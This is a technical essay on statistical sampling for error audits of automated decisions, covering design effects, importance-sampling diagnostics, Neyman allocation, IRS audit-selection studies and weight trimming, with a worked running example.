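| 0.05% | 1.05% | 0.31 | about 1,100 |
| 0.2% | 1.19% | 0.60 | 323 |
| 0.5% | 1.48% | 0.95 | 161 |
| 5.8% | 6.5% | 3.14 | 62 |

All four rows are compatible with an audit that finds no low-risk errors. In the first, the concentrated design is slightly better than uniform sampling, and in the last it is about sixteen times worse. Estimating the variance from the sample doesn't help, because a sample with no low-risk errors makes the variance look far too small. An auditor can still draw up a table like this before the audit, using error rates that seem possible, which would be more informative than any single figure.

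### Spencer's design effect

Spencer tried to bring the outcomes into the formula. He describes each outcome by a straight line plus a residual:

yᵢ = α + βPᵢ + εᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the chance of picking decision i on a single draw. Write D for Kish's design effect, ρ for the correlation between outcomes and selection probabilities, and σ for the standard deviation of the outcomes. Spencer's approximate design effect is then

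(1 − ρ²) × D + (α/σ)² × (D − 1).

A stronger correlation lowers the first term, because the selection probabilities then account for more of the variation in the outcomes. When the correlation is zero and α is small compared with σ, the result is close to Kish's.

In the running example, ρ is 0.40 and α is 0.0015, so allowing for the correlation lowers the design effect only from 18.05 to 15.2. The audit would then be worth 66 uniform reviews, still far fewer than 323.

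The rest of the gap comes from what the approximation leaves out. Spencer starts from an exact variance formula and drops two terms. One involves the correlation between the weights and the residuals, which is zero here because a straight line passes exactly through the averages of two groups. The other involves the correlation between the weights and the *squared* residuals, and it is large and negative, because outcomes vary least in the group with the largest weights. With that term restored, the formula gives 322. (The exact formula allows the same decision to be drawn twice, which explains the difference of one.)

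Spencer notes that both terms vanish if the residuals are independent of the selection probabilities. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for household income or company assets, but it can't hold for a yes-or-no outcome whose average depends on the risk score, because the variance p(1 − p) changes with the error rate. For a decision audit, calculating the variance group by group with assumed error rates therefore seems better than using Spencer's shortcut.

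*A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* also notes that neither Spencer's measure nor its own accounts for the precision gained by sampling a large fraction of the population. The concentrated design reviews 19% of the high-risk group, but that group contributes only 1% of the variance, so the omission hardly matters here.

### The same formula in simulation

People who run computer simulations also use Kish's formula, though usually not under his name. In importance sampling, they draw from a convenient distribution and weight the results to represent another. Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications have used the formula to judge such samples, and argue that it is hard to defend even as an approximation.

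They begin with the quantity the formula is supposed to approximate, which is n times the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. For an audit, that is the variance-equivalent sample size. They then retrace a derivation that Augustine Kong sketched in 1992. It uses one Taylor expansion to approximate the variance of a ratio and another to separate the weights from the outcomes, then drops a remainder. The remainder measures how the weights vary with the squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, so it is closely related to the term missing from Spencer's approximation. Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994 that the remainder isn't guaranteed to be small, but they liked that the resulting formula doesn't involve the outcomes.

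Elvira and colleagues object that Kish's formula gives a weighted sample a single effective size, although the same sample can estimate one quantity very well and another very badly. That size also can't exceed n, even though a well-chosen design can beat uniform sampling. If the organisation in the running example split its 1,000 reviews equally between the two groups, Kish's effective sample size would be 552, but the estimate would be as precise as one from about 2,700 uniformly sampled reviews.

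One of their simulations estimated the mean of a normal distribution from samples drawn around the wrong centre. The formula overstated the true effective size every time, and the gap grew as the centre moved further away. When the samples had the right centre but too wide a spread, the formula sometimes understated it. This contradicts a common belief that a low effective sample size always means the estimate has failed. The formula also understates the effective size of the concentrated design, although 323 is low for 1,000 reviews.

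Another of their examples shows that even a correct effective sample size can make people overconfident, because it compares a design only with uniform sampling, which may not be good enough. They drew directly from the distribution of interest, so all the weights were equal and the effective size was n by any definition. They then estimated the probability of increasingly rare events, and the error grew without limit relative to the probability itself. Similarly, if only 10 of the 100,000 decisions in an audit were wrong, a uniform sample of 1,000 would miss all ten about 90% of the time, even though its effective sample size would be 1,000.

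Elvira and colleagues suggest that the formula might be improved by first multiplying each weight by the size of its outcome. In an audit, this means using only the weights of the errors found. If the reviewers find 190 high-risk errors and no low-risk ones, the weights are all equal and the result is 190. If they also find one low-risk error, the result drops to 2.3. A uniform sample with 12 errors scores 12. So in nine audits out of ten, the concentrated design would score far higher than uniform sampling on this measure, even though its standard error is nearly twice as large.

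### Influence and error counts

Any check that depends on the errors found has this weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general version of it for the common practice of stopping a simulation once its estimated variance is small enough. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance has probably dropped below that tolerance, however poor the estimate still is. That sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem is mainly a proof of principle. But they also give a practical example with up to a million draws, in which the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and was misleading about the actual error.

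They propose instead to divide the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, average this share over repeated samples, and trust the estimate only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a paper on estimating the risk of large financial losses, reports the same share for a single sample alongside the effective sample size. In the concentrated design, the share is 1,900/100,000, or 0.019, in every audit, so the design fails the test whether or not the reviewers find a low-risk error. A uniform sample of 1,000 has a share of 0.001 and passes.

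However, a fixed threshold of 0.01 is a bit arbitrary when errors are rare. The largest weight as a share of the total is also the amount that one more error at that weight would add to the estimate, so it makes sense to compare it with the error rate. One error in a low-risk decision adds 1.9 points, which is more than the whole true rate, while one error in the uniform sample adds only 0.1 points. A jump of 1.9 points would matter much less if errors made up 30% of decisions.

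The table compares several diagnostics for typical samples. The largest contribution is the weight of the most heavily weighted error divided by the total weight of all the errors found.

| Diagnostic | Concentrated, no low-risk error | Concentrated, one low-risk error | Uniform, 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kish effective sample size | 55 | 55 | 1,000 |
| Effective size from errors found | 190 | 2.3 | 12 |
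| Largest contribution to the estimate | 0.5% | 66% | 8% |
| Errors found: high-risk, low-risk | 190, 0 | 190, 1 | 10, 2 |
| Largest weight as share of all weights | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The largest single contribution to the estimate is a useful diagnostic after the estimate jumps. If the estimate rises from 1.0% to 2.9%, a manager can see that one decision accounts for two-thirds of it. When the reviewers find no low-risk error, the diagnostic looks better for the concentrated design than for the uniform sample, because the estimate doesn't include the error that could dominate it. The auditor can address this by calculating what the estimate would have been if one low-risk review had found an error. Bayer and colleagues do much the same when they add a hypothetical case at the largest weight to calculate their upper limit.

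Counting the errors found in each group is the simplest check, and probably the easiest for managers to understand. If the audit found 190 high-risk errors and 0 low-risk errors, the estimate contains no direct evidence of low-risk errors. A zero could mean that such errors are very rare or that the auditor hardly looked, so the report should give the number of reviews next to the count. The auditor can also calculate the expected count in advance. At an error rate of 0.2%, finding five low-risk errors on average would take 2,500 low-risk reviews, more than twice the organisation's total budget.

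Diagnostics based on weights can also fail. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which one item accounts for just over half of the target distribution but has the same tiny chance of selection as every other item. Until the sample includes that item, all the weights are equal and the largest share looks harmless, but the estimate is about half what it should be. An audit could fail in a similar way if it selected each decision independently and the expected number of low-risk reviews was only two. About 13.5% of the time, it would review no low-risk decisions. The remaining weights would then be practically equal, and Kish's effective sample size would be close to the full number of reviews.

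Unlike people running simulations, auditors can look up the largest weight in the whole population instead of inferring it from the sample. They can do this because they set the inclusion probability of every decision, including those they never review.

### The tail index

When risk scores are continuous, the weights can take thousands of different values, and the largest one in a sample may be much smaller than the largest possible. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how heavy the upper tail is by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, such as the largest 94 in a sample of 1,000. The distribution's shape parameter k, or tail index, is higher when extreme weights are more common, and when k is above 0.5 the fitted distribution has infinite variance. The method can also replace the largest weights with smoother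 values, but the index is useful even if the auditor leaves them unchanged.

Vehtari and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the smoothed estimate needs at least 10^(1/(1 − k)) reviews to be reliable, where k is the index. That is 100 reviews at an index of 0.5, about 1,000 at 0.67 and 100,000 at 0.8. With 1,000 reviews, their procedure therefore warns when the fitted index exceeds 0.67.

An ordinary risk-based rule can reach that level. Suppose the inclusion probability is proportional to a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the decisions have scores below 0.1, but they make up only a hundredth of the sample because they are less likely to be selected. In general, the share of sampled decisions with a weight more than t times the smallest weight is 1/t², which corresponds to an index of 0.5. Real risk scores tend to cluster near zero. If their density rises towards zero in proportion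 to one over the square root of the score, the index is 0.67, which is the warning level for 1,000 reviews.

The method suits the running example less well. The largest 94 weights are 50 weights of 1,900 and 44 of 5.3, and no smooth curve describes such a set. The weights also have a hard upper limit, so in theory the index would be negative and the method would give no warning. The fit uses only the weights, so its result would be the same with or without a low-risk error.

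One version of the index accounts for outcomes by multiplying each weight by its outcome. In an audit without low-risk errors, this leaves 190 values of 5.3 and 810 zeros, which show no sign of a heavy tail. For outcomes that can be zero, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in an earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, recommend multiplying the weight by √(1 + h²) instead, where h is the outcome. This raises a wrong decision's weight by 41% and leaves a correct one's unchanged, so the 50 large weights stay in the calculation even when no low-risk review finds an error. This seems the better choice for audits, although the fitted index would still mean little with only two distinct weights.

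An upper limit on the weights doesn't guarantee a stable estimate either. In one simulation with 10,000 draws, Vehtari and colleagues used weights that always had an upper limit and added dimensions to make the problem harder. By 128 dimensions, all but a few of the weights were practically zero, and the limit was so far above the observed weights that the estimates behaved as if there were none. A limit as high as 1,900 is similarly little help in an audit.

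## How does the best sample for catching errors differ from the best sample for measuring them?

The concentrated design reviews high-risk decisions at 361 times the rate of low-risk ones, because the organisation wants to catch errors. If the organisation only wanted to measure the error rate, it would review high-risk decisions at about nine times the rate of low-risk ones. That design would have about a third of the concentrated design's standard error and would catch about a third as many errors.

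### The square-root rule

Write S_g for the standard deviation of the outcomes in group g, which is √(p_g(1 − p_g)). It follows from the running example's variance formula that one more review in the group lowers the variance by about (N_g S_g/n_g)²/N². If this saving is larger in one group than in another, the auditor can reduce the total variance by moving a review there. No such move helps once N_g S_g/n_g is the same in every group, and that happens when

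n_g/N_g is proportional to √(p_g(1 − p_g)).

The left side is the inclusion probability. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.4 in the high-risk group and 0.0447 in the low-risk group. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 2,000 and 4,244, so the rule assigns 320 reviews to high-risk decisions and 680 to low-risk ones. The review rates are 6.4% and 0.72%, a ninefold difference, although the error rates differ by a factor of 100. The standard error is 0.195 percentage points, and a uniform sample would need about 3,100 reviews to match it.

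The concentrated design is far from this balance. One extra low-risk review would lower its variance about 1,600 times as much as one extra high-risk review would.

The rule directs reviews to decisions whose outcome is uncertain, which are not always the ones most likely to be wrong. If the organisation had another group in which 98% of decisions were wrong, a reviewer trying to catch errors would start there. But a reviewer measuring the error rate would review that group no more intensively than one in which 2% were wrong, because p(1 − p) is the same for both.

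This form of the rule assumes a fixed number of reviews in each group. If the system instead chooses at random, separately for each decision, whether to review it, and the auditor uses the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the best inclusion probability is proportional to √p. The ratio in the running example would then be ten rather than nine. The two versions differ substantially only for decisions that are more likely wrong than right.

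### What measurement costs in errors caught

To catch as many errors as possible, the organisation would assign all 1,000 reviews to the high-risk group and find 200 errors on average. It would then have no way to estimate errors in the low-risk group. Each review moved to that group reduces the expected number of errors caught by about 0.2, however many have already moved, but the gain in precision gets smaller each time.

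| Allocation | High-risk reviews | Low-risk reviews | Ratio of review rates | Standard error (points) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 950 | 50 | 361 | 0.603 | 190 |
| Proportional to risk | 840 | 160 | 100 | 0.341 | 168 |
| In between | 600 | 400 | 29 | 0.225 | 121 |
| Best for measurement | 320 | 680 | 9 | 0.195 | 65 |
| Uniform | about 50 | about 950 | 1 | 0.341 | 12 |

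Moving the first 110 reviews out of the concentrated design catches 22 fewer errors but reduces the standard error by 43%. Moving the last 280, from the in-between allocation to the best one for measurement, catches 55 fewer errors and reduces the standard error by only 0.03 points. An organisation that wants both to catch errors and to measure them therefore has little reason to go all the way to the best allocation for measurement.

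Sampling in proportion to risk gives the same standard error as uniform sampling, which ignores the risk scores. When each decision is selected independently, the variance depends on the sum of 1/π over the wrong decisions, where π is a decision's probability of being selected. Under uniform sampling, each of the 1,190 wrong decisions adds 100, for a total of 119,000. Under proportional sampling, π is 0.84 times the error rate, so a group of N_g decisions adds N_g/0.84 whatever its error rate, and the total is again 119,000. The square-root rule lies between the two. If the scores are right, proportional sampling therefore catches fourteen times as many errors as uniform sampling and measures the error rate just as precisely.

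Even the best design for measurement finds only 1.4 low-risk errors on average, and about a quarter of audits find none. Finding so few matters less with 680 low-risk reviews than with 50. If the reviews find no errors, the exact upper limit on the low-risk error rate is 0.44% rather than 5.8%. One low-risk error adds 0.14 percentage points to the estimate rather than 1.9.

### The rule needs the answer in advance

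To apply the square-root rule, the auditor must know the error rate in each group, which is what the audit is meant to find out. In practice the auditor estimates the rates from risk scores or past results, which may be wrong.

With two large groups, the rule works fairly well even when the assumed error rates are far off, because it uses their square roots. Suppose the auditor believed that 0.02% of low-risk decisions were wrong, a tenth of the true rate. The rule would assign 402 reviews to the group, and the standard error would be 0.225 points, only 15% above the optimum. If the auditor's figure were a hundred times too low, the low-risk group would get 175 reviews and the standard error would be 0.327, still slightly better than uniform sampling. The concentrated design would be optimal only if about one low-risk decision in 800,000 were wrong. Since the group contains 95,000 decisions,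 that amounts to assuming the group has no errors.

Scores for individual decisions are more dangerous, because a model can estimate that some of them have almost no chance of being wrong. Suppose it gave a few low-risk decisions a score of one in a million when their true chance of being wrong was one in 500. The square-root rule would review them about 45 times less often than it should. Each would have a weight of about 6,200, more than three times the largest weight in the concentrated design.

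Using estimates from past audits can make matters worse. If an audit found no errors in the low-risk group, the estimated standard deviation for that group would be zero. An auditor who put that estimate into the rule would give the group no reviews the following year and would never find out that the estimate was wrong.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) deals with this by never letting the audit probability fall below a chosen floor. In its setting, every case has an automated score, but only some are audited. For a fixed average audit rate, the best audit probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between score and audit result. If the score is a correct probability p, this expected squared gap is p(1 − p), so the rule is the same as Neyman's. The paper proposes sorting cases into risk tiers and estimating the gap in each tier from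 past audits. It also proves that uniform auditing can be arbitrarily less efficient than the best rule when the gaps vary enough between cases.

An appendix to *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* attributes the version of the rule that has a floor to a 2024 paper by Zrnic and Candès. The floor protects against an estimate of zero, but the theory assumes its value has already been chosen. The efficiency result also assumes that the auditor knows the true gaps, and for rare errors the auditor can't learn them from a few dozen past audits.

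### One sample for two jobs at the IRS

The most detailed test of combining detection and measurement comes from the IRS. Henderson and colleagues used results from its random research audits for tax years 2006 to 2014, which covered about 12,800 to 15,600 returns a year. Because auditors had examined every return, the researchers could check what any selection method would have found and how accurate its estimate would have been.

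The researchers treated each year's research sample as the whole population of taxpayers. In each of 20 repeats, every method selected 600 returns a year to audit from the same random 80% of the returns. A random forest model used 500 pieces of information from each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would bring in. Audit results arrived with a delay, so the selection for 2008 could use only audits from 2006, and every method selected at random in the first two years. Each method also estimated the average adjustment across all taxpayers every year.

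The greedy method audited the returns with the highest predicted adjustments and used the model's predictions to estimate the average. Another method chose a tenth of its audits at random and the rest as the greedy method did. The researchers estimated the average from that method's audits twice, once with the model and once from the random tenth alone.

Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works in five steps:

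1. It selects the returns with the highest predictions for certain. In the two versions reported below, these take up 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
2. It passes the predictions through a curve whose steepness sets how strongly the remaining 120 audits favour high predictions.
3. It groups returns with similar values into bins, each with at least as many returns as there are audits left to assign.
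4. It gives each bin a selection probability based on its average value, but never less than a set minimum.
5. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin and then picks a return at random within it.

Every return therefore has a known inclusion probability, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator gives an unbiased estimate. The 480 returns selected with certainty have a weight of 1 and add nothing to the variance.

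Henderson and colleagues call the minimum in step 4 "trimming", but it differs from weight trimming, which replaces large weights after the draw. Their minimum applies before the draw, so it limits the weights without adding bias. The weights can still be large, however. With a minimum of 2.5%, a bin gets at least three of the 120 draws on average, so a return in a bin of 3,000 could have a weight of 1,000.

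The table gives revenue over all nine years. Bias is the average percentage by which the estimates missed the true average, spread is their standard deviation across repeats, and total error combines the two. The last column shows the share of audits that changed the tax owed by less than $200.

| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Total error | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, model estimate | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
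| One-tenth random, model estimate | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| One-tenth random, random portion only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, version 1 | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Bin sampling, version 2 | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Bin sampling brought in more than three times as much revenue as random auditing, and nearly as much as the greedy method. The confidence intervals for revenue overlap among all the methods except random auditing, so the study doesn't show that bin sampling raises less than greedy selection. The totals include the two years in which every method chose at random, so bin sampling's advantage over random auditing was larger in the later years.

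However, the estimates were much less precise than random audits would have given. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for uniform samples, the 600 audits in version 2 were about as precise as 216 random ones, and those in version 1 about as precise as 135. Version 2 yielded $1 million (2.4%) less revenue than version 1, but its spread was about a fifth smaller. This difference resembles the top of the running example's trade-off.

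Using only the random portion is the simplest way to get an unbiased estimate, and it resembles what the IRS does when it keeps research audits apart from the rest. It did worse than bin sampling because it ignores 540 of the 600 audits. The paper reports that bin sampling reduced the variance by 16% and 35% compared with this approach, but these figures match the falls in the standard deviation. The variance itself fell by about 31% and 57%. Henderson and colleagues also tried larger random portions:

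| Random portion | Revenue | Spread of the random-portion estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $41.3M | 37.4% |
| 20% | $38.7M | 29.9% |
| 40% | $33.1M | 20.6% |

At 40%, the estimate was steadier than with either version of bin sampling, but revenue was more than $7 million lower than with version 2.

### Is an unbiased estimate worth the extra error?

Despite a bias of 16.4%, the greedy method had lower total error than both versions of bin sampling. The method that chose a tenth of its audits at random and used the model for the estimate had the lowest total error, slightly below that of 600 random audits, and raised more than three times as much revenue as those audits. Part of the reason is that the model learns from earlier years, whereas the bin-sampling estimate uses only the current year's audits.

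Henderson and colleagues nevertheless reject the model estimates for many public uses because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. They cite 2018 federal guidance that asked agencies for statistically valid estimates of improper payments. A real agency would also struggle to detect the bias. The researchers knew it was 6.1% because they had the answer for every return, which an agency would not have. An agency could compare the model's estimate with the random portion's, but a spread of 37.4% would hide a bias of that size. Bias also doesn't average out over the years as random error does.

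Still, an estimate that typically misses by 27% or 34% isn't much use for setting a single year's policy either. Unbiasedness seems most useful to an organisation that can average several audits or afford more random reviews. An organisation that has to act on a single small audit might reasonably prefer the model's estimate if it had strong evidence from elsewhere that the model's bias was small.

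The figures don't support fine comparisons. With 20 repeats and spreads this large, chance could explain the biases of 0.4%, 1.5% and 4.3% measured for the unbiased methods. The reason for calling them unbiased is the proof. For random auditing, the total error is lower than the spread. That shouldn't happen if both describe the same estimates, so the two figures were probably calculated in slightly different ways.

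### How far the tax results carry over

The IRS deliberately includes more returns from some groups in its research sample. By 2014, the average adjustment was $5,024 in the sample but $1,218 after weighting to represent the country. Random audits of actual taxpayers would therefore bring in less per audit than the simulated ones did. Henderson and colleagues used the IRS's weights to estimate the average but not to select returns. They suggest a real system could first draw a very large research sample and then choose audits from it.

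The weights also depend on the share of returns audited. Auditing 600 of some 11,000 returns covers about 5% of them, but the tax system has more than 140 million. With a similar budget and rule, the weights there would be far larger.

The researchers also made the data less extreme than real audit results. They reduced the top 1% of adjustments to the value at the 99th percentile and set negative ones to zero. They assumed that every audit costs the same, although complicated returns take longer, and they left out the effect of audits on people's willingness to pay taxes. Research audits check nearly the whole return, while ordinary enforcement audits look at particular issues, so results from the two may not be interchangeable.

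Bin sampling may also have benefited from more tuning, since the researchers tried up to 480 combinations of settings for it and eight for the method with a random portion. They chose the best combinations on five separate random subsets, which helps, but those subsets came from the same tax returns as the final test.

Some of the findings also held in other tests. The results were similar with 1,000 audits a year instead of 600. On US survey data, where the task was to find people with high incomes while estimating the average income, the same two versions of bin sampling had biases of 0.2% and 1.3%. Another method, which favours uncertain predictions, found more income but had a bias of 13.4%.

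That rival method also did poorly on the tax data. It selected more high-income returns for audit than the greedy method did, because the model's errors were larger there, but it brought in no more revenue. This bears on the square-root rule because uncertain cases are valuable for measurement when the auditor knows their inclusion probabilities and weights them accordingly. The rival method used neither known probabilities nor weights, so auditing uncertain cases did not give it an unbiased estimate.

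### Spreading the probabilities more evenly

Several of the same researchers then looked for a simpler way to set the balance in *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, 2022). They explain that the natural approach is to maximise expected revenue minus a multiple of the variance. But the variance depends on the chance that each pair of returns is selected together, which makes the calculation unmanageable for large samples.

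They replaced the variance with entropy, a measure of how evenly the selection probabilities are spread. For a single draw, the solution is

π(x) proportional to exp(φ(x)/β),

where φ(x) is the predicted reward from case x, and β sets how much evenness counts. A large β gives nearly uniform sampling, and a small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest predictions. For a batch of audits, the method multiplies the probabilities by the number of audits, selects for certain any case whose result exceeds 1, and recalculates the rest. A second version favours probabilities close to the predicted rewards instead of equal ones.

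If the predictions in the running example were exactly right, a β of 0.09 would give the ninefold ratio that is best for measurement. A β of 0.034 would reproduce the concentrated design, and at 0.02 only about one review in 1,000 would go to a low-risk decision. Small changes in β can therefore have large effects on the weights, and the formula sets no minimum probability. An auditor should calculate the largest weight before choosing β.

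Chugg and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets: two on incomes, one on voter turnout and one on the cost of insurance claims. They sampled between 1% and 10% of cases in each period. At the same reward, both versions usually had lower variance than bin sampling, with occasional exceptions when the reward was low. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator had the least bias and the model's own estimate had the most.

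They also tried sampling in proportion to the predicted reward. The estimate would have zero variance if every prediction were exactly right, and on some data this method beat random sampling on both reward and precision. A model might predict someone's income almost exactly, but for a yes-or-no outcome even a perfect risk score is only a probability. That is why proportional sampling only tied with uniform sampling in the running example. Chugg and colleagues warn that the variance is large when the model's errors are large.

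A third estimator in their tests, called doubly robust, starts from the model's predictions for all cases and uses the weighted reviews only to correct them. This helps when the predictions are close to the outcomes, but it would do little about rare errors in low-risk cases. If the model predicts a 0.2% chance of an error and the reviewer finds one, the correction is 0.998 times the weight, so in the concentrated design the estimate would still jump by 1.9 points.

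Turnout was the only yes-or-no outcome in the study, and voting is far more common than errors among low-risk decisions. The results are good evidence that smoother probabilities can improve the trade-off for incomes and claims, but we can infer little from them about an audit in which one group has an error rate of 0.2%.

### The IRS's redesigned research audits

Henderson and colleagues reported that the IRS was drawing on this and related research to improve how it selects audits, though it would not use their models directly. The agency has since changed its research audits but kept a separate sample for measurement.

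The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes in *Tax Gap* (2024) how the IRS changed its research sample of tax returns. The IRS had already cut the sample to about 4,000 returns for 2017. For 2019, it tried a new process that uses models to score each return for the risk and likely size of misreporting, then draws two samples. Any return can be selected for the first sample, which has 1,500 returns. The second has 2,500 of the remaining returns, selected because they are likely to produce a large change in tax. For 2020, with a backlog from the pandemic, the IRS drew only the first sample, and it brought back the second for 2021.

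According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, the IRS's research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-income workers, and now include fewer than 500. IRS officials told the GAO that the smaller samples would make the estimate of the tax gap less certain. To make up for this, the IRS is looking for ways to combine research audits with enforcement audits. Combining them without bias would be hard unless the IRS also knew how likely each return was to face an enforcement audit.

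The IRS had finished much of the missing documentation for its selection models by August 2025, but work on a process for validating the models was on hold. Staff cuts may weaken the models further. Officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expect that with fewer audits, the agency will have too little data to train new models reliably or retrain existing ones when tax law changes.

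Nobody outside the IRS can yet judge how the redesign has affected the estimate. The latest projection, a net tax gap of $606 billion for 2022, draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Those audits predate the new samples. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported that the IRS had not published an update by mid-November 2026.

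## What does capping the largest weights gain, and what does it hide?

After the reviews are done, an organisation can't change how it selected them, but it can change the weights. Weight trimming replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. In the running example, a cap of 300 reduces the typical total error of the concentrated design from 0.60 percentage points to just under 0.20. But it does so by counting each low-risk error found as 300 errors instead of 1,900, so the audit would miss most of a real rise in such errors.

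### Trimming step by step

Henry (2011), in *Weight Adjustment Methods and Their Impact on Sample-Based Inference*, describes the usual procedure. The statistician chooses a cap, lowers every weight above it to the cap, and spreads the excess over the other cases so that the weights still add up to the same total. An auditor who knows the number of decisions N can skip the last step and leave the total short. With wᵢ for the weight of decision i and c for the cap, the estimate is then

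Trimmed estimate = (1/N) × Σ min(wᵢ, c) × yᵢ, with the sum running over the reviewed decisions.

In the running example, a cap of 300 does not change the high-risk weights of 5.3. If the reviewers find no low-risk errors, the estimate is about 1.0% with or without the cap. If they find one, the cap lowers the estimate from 2.9% to 1.3%, and if they find two, from 4.8% to 1.6%.

The bias follows from the inclusion probabilities. Without a cap, each wrong decision counts as one error on average. With a cap below its weight wᵢ, it still has a 1/wᵢ chance of being selected but then contributes only c, which averages out to c/wᵢ. The estimate therefore loses 1 − c/wᵢ for each such decision:

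Bias = −(1/N) × Σ (1 − c/wᵢ), with the sum running over all wrong decisions whose weight exceeds the cap, reviewed or not.

The cap reduces the weight of each of the 190 low-risk errors by 1 − 300/1,900, or 84%. This lowers the estimated number of errors by 160 on average, so the bias is −0.16 percentage points and the estimate averages 1.03% instead of 1.19%. *Tail stabilization of importance sampling estimators* (2022) derives the same result for simulations, where the size of the bias is the share of draws with weights above the cap, times the average product of outcome and excess weight among those draws.

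In return, the low-risk part of the standard error shrinks in proportion to the weight, from 0.60 points to 0.095. Adding the high-risk part gives a standard error of 0.11 points. The total error is the square root of 0.11² + 0.16², or just under 0.20 points. This is a large improvement and is also better than the 0.34 points of a uniform sample of 1,000 reviews.

However, most of the improvement comes from almost ignoring the low-risk reviews. An auditor who discarded them and reported only the high-risk errors would have a total error of 0.199 points, compared with 0.195 for the cap of 300. The sample is expected to contain only 0.1 low-risk errors, so assuming there are none is usually closer to the truth than multiplying any that turn up by 1,900.

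The best cap depends on the low-risk error rate, which the audit is meant to measure. If the reviewers expect to find m low-risk errors, a number that depends on that rate, the total error is lowest when the cap is about m/(m + 1) of the low-risk weight. For m = 0.1, the best cap is one eleventh of 1,900, or about 173, and the total error is 0.190 points. For m = 5, the best cap would be five-sixths of the weight, and trimming would hardly matter.

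### Spreading the excess over other cases

The cap of 300 reduces the sum of the weights from 100,000 to 20,000. Many surveys would restore the missing 80,000 by dividing it among the weights of the cases below the cap. The trimming function in a standard survey package for the programming language R does this automatically, according to R Documentation's *Trim sampling weights*.

In the running example, the only observations below the cap are the 950 high-risk reviews. Spreading the excess weight over them would add about 84 to each one's weight, raising it from 5.3 to 89.5. The 190 high-risk errors would then count as 17,000 errors, and the estimate would average 17.0%, fourteen times the true rate. Spreading the excess assumes that the untrimmed cases resemble the trimmed ones. Here the untrimmed cases have a hundred times the error rate of the trimmed ones, because the organisation used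 the risk scores to separate them.

Leaving the trimmed weights unscaled avoids this problem only if the auditor divides by N. The ratio estimator divides by the sum of the trimmed weights, which is 20,000, so it would give 5.15%. Multiplying every trimmed weight by five to restore the original total would give the same figure.

If the auditor instead returned the excess to the low-risk group, all 50 low-risk reviews would go back to a weight of 1,900, and the trimming would have no effect.

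Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke explain in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias* that when a survey deliberately samples some groups more heavily than others, some weights are large by design and do not count as outliers. Statisticians then trim within each group. In the running example, every weight in a group is the same, so a statistician following this rule would trim nothing. Trimming is mainly meant for weights that are large by accident, for example because few people in a group responded, whereas the weight of 1,900 comes from the organisation's own allocation.

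### How statisticians choose the cap

Most official surveys cap weights at a simple multiple of a typical weight. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues reviewed six surveys that cover several countries or US states and found that five trimmed their weights. The European Social Survey capped weights at four times the mean. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress capped them at 3.5 times the median for public school students and 4.5 times for private school students. The surveys' documents included the reason for trimming, which was to reduce variance and total error, but not the reason for choosing one rule over another.

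Other rules account for how spread out the weights are. One caps weights at the median plus four or five times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the weights). The international adult skills survey PIAAC sets its cap at 3.5 times the median, multiplied by the square root of Kish's design effect, so it trims less when the weights vary more. A rule called "contribution to entropy" limits each squared weight to ten times the average squared weight. The table applies these rules to the concentrated design, where every rule makes the total too low.

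| Rule | Cap | Average estimate when the true rate is 1.19% | Average estimate when the true rate is 1.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median plus 4 interquartile ranges | 5.3 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 3.5 × median | 18 | 1.00% | 1.01% |
| PIAAC rule | 78 | 1.01% | 1.04% |
| Example in this section | 300 | 1.03% | 1.15% |
| 4 × mean | 400 | 1.04% | 1.20% |
| Contribution to entropy, first pass | 1,344 | 1.13% | 1.67% |
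| No cap | none | 1.19% | 1.95% |

The last column assumes that 1% of low-risk decisions are wrong instead of 0.2%. The rules based on the median miss nearly all of these errors because 95% of the reviews come from the high-risk group, which makes the median weight a high-risk weight and the interquartile range zero. These rules suit a sample with a few stray large weights, and none of them uses information about errors.

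Another approach is to choose the cap with the lowest estimated mean squared error. Henry traces it to Cox and McGrath, who in 1981 calculated the estimate at a series of possible caps and treated the untrimmed estimate as the truth to estimate the bias. Frank Potter later tried twenty caps on several survey variables, ranked them for each variable, and chose the cap with the best average rank.

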